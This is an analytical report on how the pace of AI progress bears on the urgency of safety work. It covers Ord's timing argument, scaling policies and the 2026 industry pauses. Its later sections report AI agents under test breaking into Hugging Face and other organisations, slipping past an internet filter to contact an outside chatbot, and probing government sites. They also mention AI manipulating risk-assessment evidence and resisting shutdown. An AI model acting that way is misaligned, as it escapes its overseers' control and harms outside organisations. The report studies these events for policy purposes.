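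These percentages are rough because they depend on which year is taken as the start of the trend and leave out what is known about its causes. For example, spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate for another decade. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute could probably keep growing at its recent pace through 2030, so the known limits do not clearly stop progress within the 35 months of the example. A critic who expects progress to level off sooner needs evidence for that earlier date.

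### Is early work wasted?

A stronger objection is to the fourth premise. Dangerous AI may come soon enough to matter, but researchers don't know what future systems will be like, so they may solve the wrong problem. For example, Yudkowsky's mathematical work between 2005 and 2007 concerned an AI that rewrites itself after proving that the new version is acceptable, but developers don't build today's language models that way.

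Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), accepted much of this objection. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see its form or the best way to deal with it, a problem he called "nearsightedness". He then described four effects that can make early work more valuable.

| Effect | Better early or late? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Late | People know more about which problem matters and have better tools |
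| Course setting | Early | A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens |
| Self-improvement | Early | People can use new skills or a better-run organisation for longer |
| Growth | Early | Money and recruits can bring in more money and recruits |
| Serial depth | Early | Some research has stages that people can't do at the same time |

Work has serial depth, in Ord's sense, when each step depends on the last. Skyscraper builders, for example, have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next, so hiring twice as many builders will not halve the time. The programme in the worked example has the same problem if its 36 months consist of such steps. Ord was least certain about this effect because he did not know how many years ahead such research had to begin.

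Ord guessed that research on particular risks done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on the field's growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as if it were done later. He recommended that people first concentrate on building up the field and choosing its direction, and leave most research on particular risks until later.

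He made an exception for early research that helps people decide whether a risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility or attracts supporters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did some of this in 2016.

The mixed record since then fits Ord's account. Learning from human preferences carried over from simulated robots and games to chatbots because it did not depend on the details of those systems. Early researchers can reduce the risk of wasted work by choosing such methods, although they can't always tell in advance which ones will last.

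Ord's advice also depends on the pace of AI progress. In 2014 he used surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, roughly 25 to 35 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is close to the earlier of those dates but only 12 years away. A faster forecast would leave much less time. By his own reasoning, a shorter timeline strengthens the case for starting direct research on particular risks now, which he had expected to be most useful later, rather than spending years preparing for it.

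### Does harm wait for adoption?

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should treat AI like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world, but over decades. Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their central claim that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Between development and deployment, companies, governments and users have many chances to influence what happens, so how fast capabilities grow matters less.

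This changes what premise 3 should measure. Suppose that harm requires wide adoption, which takes five years after AI reaches 32 times today's capability. The deadline then moves from 35 months to 95 on the slower trend, and from 20 to 80 on the faster one. The 36-month programme finishes more than three years before either deadline, and the faster trend shortens the total time by only about 16%.

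Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate safety argument against premise 1. They think people can keep control of AI without first aligning it, and that this requires no scientific breakthrough and does not seem particularly hard. They note that a reader can accept either argument without the other.

The first argument works well for harms that need many users or slow organisations. An AI system cannot harm a hospital's patients before the hospital installs it. The argument works less well when one developer or user could do serious damage. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval or reform an institution.

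AI companies also adopt their own systems exceptionally quickly. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's new code. The essay *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as an important difference from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, advances depend on feedback between research and use in the outside world. If a company can develop dangerous AI without that feedback, slow adoption elsewhere will not delay the danger.

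Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems just by improving its own design. These obstacles limit how quickly AI can change the economy, but it is less clear that they limit what a system inside a company can do to computers it can already access.

Slow institutions also delay safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control as an example of resistance to change, since it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. An organisation that takes twenty years to adopt a useful system may take just as long to adopt protection against a harmful one. Slow adoption therefore gives people more time to prepare safeguards, but it also means they need more time to put them in place.

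Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, explains that the most promising ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones. These methods work less well if capability rises quickly. Trial and error also becomes harder, because people have less time to find a fault in one model before they rely on the next.

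*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says the urgency of work on governance and alignment cannot be overstated. That goes too far, since Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect some harms to arrive slowly. Their argument is weaker for dangers that could come from a single system or a small group of people.

### Harms that have already happened

Some people think safety work is urgent however fast AI progresses, because AI is already hurting people. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in a blog post, compares the story of AI to that of climate science. She lists security breaches, misinformation, job loss, deception, discrimination and misuse as harms happening today.

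This position doesn't dispute any premise of the lead-time argument, but it makes premise 3 unnecessary. If a system already treats job applicants unfairly, we can know that fixing it is urgent without forecasting AGI, because every month of delay hurts more applicants.

Pace still affects how much harm the delay does. Suppose a system makes 1,000 unfair decisions a month. Fixing it a year late allows 12,000 unfair decisions if use stays the same, but about 17,000 if use doubles over the year. The extra harm in this example comes from growth in use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

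Recent examples suggest that people should watch present systems closely. AI companions and the mental-health problems that some call "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections mostly did not happen. Researchers who worked only on predicted dangers would have missed harms that users were already experiencing.

However, urgent work on present harms does not replace preparation that must begin long before it is needed. A method that corrects biased hiring decisions may do nothing to stop a more capable agent from resisting shutdown. Work on present and future harms competes for the same researchers and money, but taking one kind of harm seriously is no reason to deny the other.

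### Planning for an uncertain date

Ord warns policymakers against planning around whichever plausible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot responsibly plan as though it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because it may last until it is too late for anything but crude measures.

He recommends preparing for transformative AI to arrive early while continuing some projects that need many years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months, though he thought later dates more likely. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for an early date. People who already specialise in the risks may instead neglect work that takes five years or more.

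One of his examples is writing a book, which he estimates needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. To match a project that has its effect immediately, the book needs to be only 25% more valuable (1 / 0.8 = 1.25).

The sooner someone expects advanced AI, the more valuable a long project has to be to justify choosing it over a short one. Ord cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a median of 2030, four years away. On that forecast, such AI is more likely than not to arrive within five years, so a book that takes five years would have to be more than twice as valuable as a project that can be done immediately.

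The same safety work may do more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, so a researcher deciding which case to plan for has to weigh that difference as well as the odds. Suppose she accepts Ord's 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives within five years. Later arrival is then four times as likely, so planning for those five years is the better choice only if her work would do more than four times as much good with an early arrival as with a late one.

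MacAskill and Taylor compared the good that people could do if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Others had argued that work aimed at an early date does the most good, because the risk is higher and few people are preparing. MacAskill and Taylor agreed with both points but noted that later dates give people time to learn more and to gather money and staff. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by two to six between 2027 and 2035.

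They also estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to reduce it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. They thought experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly manage this, and so should focus on early automation. Donors might do more good by preparing for automation around 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. Work on making the future better if people keep control seemed most valuable when automation is more than ten years away.

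MacAskill and Taylor call this a rough research note, and the value estimate is especially uncertain. It depends heavily on their judgement that later dates would give authoritarian governments more influence and that early dates would put power in fewer hands. Their comparison of researchers and donors is more convincing, since an expert can change projects in a week but a new institute takes years to build.

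*What timelines to act on* draws a similar conclusion about careers. Staff at leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should concentrate on very early dates, while secondary-school students should plan for later ones, even if they all make the same forecast. The students will need years of training before they can do much about an early arrival.

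## How have judgements about the pace changed what researchers and companies do?

The belief that AI is advancing too fast led one research institute to put politics ahead of research. It also influenced company safety policies and calls for a slowdown in 2026. But most of that year's pauses followed security breaches, and competition was the main reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

### Two public statements in 2023

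OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wrote that labs were in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody could reliably understand. No leading lab paused, and Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

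In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement addressed how serious the danger is but not how soon it might come, and signing it did not require them to change their plans.

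Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Ord's point about nearsightedness supports him on research into particular risks. But Amodei also wants extra time now for public debate about how to use AI, and a pause in 2023 would have provided time for that too.

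### MIRI turns to policy

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in a MIRI update on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long it would take to reach AGI. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6 years.

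MIRI's shift is the clearest case of a judgement about pace changing an institution's work, but pace was only part of the reason. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, MIRI had concluded that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Its staff already expected AGI fairly soon, and GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) cites both less hope of solving alignment in time and more hope of an agreement between governments.

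MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. Bourgon admitted that these efforts were very unlikely to succeed but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

One person at MIRI disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. They expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation over the following one to three years. The forecast has held up fairly well for US federal law. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that discussions of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, and later that year the heads of two leading companies called for slower progress.

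### Thresholds instead of dates

Companies took a different approach, tying safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to deal with risks that could appear quickly because the technology was advancing exponentially. Such a policy works in four steps:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.
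2. It tests its models for this ability as they improve.
3. If a model has the ability, or the developer cannot rule it out, the developer must add stronger safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops training or releasing more capable models until they are.

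People can agree on the policy whether they expect a model to reach the threshold next year or in 2040, because it doesn't require them to forecast the date. But the developer still has to notice that a model is approaching the threshold in time to prepare, and whether it can do so depends on how fast models improve.

Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. At the rates given earlier, effective compute grows between 10-fold and 30-fold a year. The time it takes to grow sixfold is:

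12 · ln 6 / ln 10 ≈ 9.3 months

or, at the faster rate:

12 · ln 6 / ln 30 ≈ 6.3 months

A safeguard that takes a year to build would be late in both cases if work on it began at the edge of the buffer. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also extended the longest allowed interval between full tests from three months to six, because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

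Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bases one threshold on the pace of AI progress. It calls for much stronger safeguards once a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the threshold, but it used a more recent and probably faster period for comparison. The speed-up could therefore be more than twofold relative to 2018–2024, although only the part caused by AI would count towards the threshold.

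The policy led Anthropic to introduce its third level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. Within months of the first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish such frameworks.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Under the original policy, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety requirements, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 removed this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons:

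- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer show the risk was low. The tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models existed by the time it ended.
- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed thresholds, but politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
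- **Requirements beyond one company.** The strictest security standard that RAND describes, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The company also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

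Rapid progress made slow tests obsolete, which contributed to Anthropic's decision not to keep its pledge, but competition explains the decision better. If the pace of progress had been the main concern, Anthropic would have had more reason to keep the pledge.

Version 3.0 of the policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models if it has a significant lead and no competitor will soon catch up, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes no such commitment if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when people would most want somebody to slow down. Amodei has since acknowledged that being ahead also accelerates the field, so a pause by a leading company might slow its rivals a little. The policy's argument leaves out this benefit.

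*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Critics cared more about the broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people now expected Anthropic to make some safety efforts, but none that would interfere much with its business plans.

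### Using AI to speed up safety work

If safety research is too slow, companies can also try to speed it up with AI. The 2026 policy introduced a public list of safety goals, including a largely automated way to attack Anthropic's systems that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its paid bug-hunting programme. Anthropic also planned to have AI search the records of its development work for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

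Automation could shorten the research part of a safety project. But Anthropic warns that once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people must consider that the AI may have manipulated the evidence. Checking for manipulation takes up human time that automation was supposed to save.

### The pauses of 2026

Measurements of pace influenced the debate before the main incidents of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart of time horizons helped inspire calls for a slowdown, including those from Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders. The campaign took its slogan from a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

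That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The table lists the main pauses that followed. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

| Month | Company | What it paused or delayed | Background or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training for products, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and stricter security |
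| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier RL environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had evaded internet restrictions and probed US government sites |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, until January | Better protection of weights and better alignment |

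Incidents best explain the August and September pauses. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent that got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government sites over the summer. Neither explanation depends on a forecast of AI progress. Anthropic's November delay is more likely to reflect a judgement about pace, since Amodei said that no safety incident had caused it.

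### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thought the attack would have been much worse with more capable agents, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

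He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, to check safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, in ways that allow each side to verify compliance.

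Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment, but he did not propose to stop training models.

Suppose that a critical level is five doublings away and that AI's capability doubles every four months, so it would arrive in 20 months. To gain a year, developers would have to stretch each doubling to 6.4 months:

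(20 + 12) / 5 = 6.4

That is still slightly faster than the 207-day doubling time METR measured for 2019 to early 2025, which fits Amodei's remark that progress would still seem fast. Gaining two years would require slowing progress to less than half its original speed, with a doubling time of 8.8 months.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If Musk is right, pacing would do little to address one of Dario Amodei's two main concerns, that companies use AI privately to build more AI.

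### Zuckerberg, Trump and the White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example supports letting each company decide whether to delay, but a company that delays alone risks losing ground to its rivals, which is why Anthropic had dropped its pledge.

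President Trump was more strongly opposed to slowing down. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Amodei also worries about losing the lead to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind.

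On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". These terms could help outsiders learn what companies are doing but do not require anyone to slow down.

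### Proposals for a speed limit

Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a US law. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles:

- Companies assess risks before they start training a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
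- The government or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators work inside companies.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Regulators can stop training or deployment if safeguards do not match a model's abilities.

The waiting period limits an intelligence explosion because each round of improvement has to last at least that long. A 90-day wait allows at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast AI does research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait for its own models, which would allow 26 rounds a year. Its staff can use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. None of these waits limits how much AI can improve in a single round.

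Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and made up for some of the delay. At one doubling every four months, six weeks is a little over a third of a doubling.

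Some people saw the delay as marketing because Anthropic had listed its shares on the Nasdaq 11 days before the essay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot check either the original training date or the new one. But it also notes that in October Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month, among the risks to investors in its share prospectus. A false statement there could have legal consequences, and a list of risks is an unlikely place for marketing. The delay was probably real, but it was small, and Anthropic kept releasing products.

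Evaluators working inside AI companies could make such claims easier to check. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Society could relax these limits as safety methods improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that they did not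 know whether other labs followed comparable standards.

One proposal for limiting AI capability would measure it mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it would give companies a common scale. But the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model can make it much more capable without improving the base model's perplexity. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss an advance like the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

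Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal. A ban would not depend on forecasts of when such AI will arrive. But lawmakers would still need a test to recognise it before someone builds it, and Anthropic had trouble devising such tests even for biological weapons.
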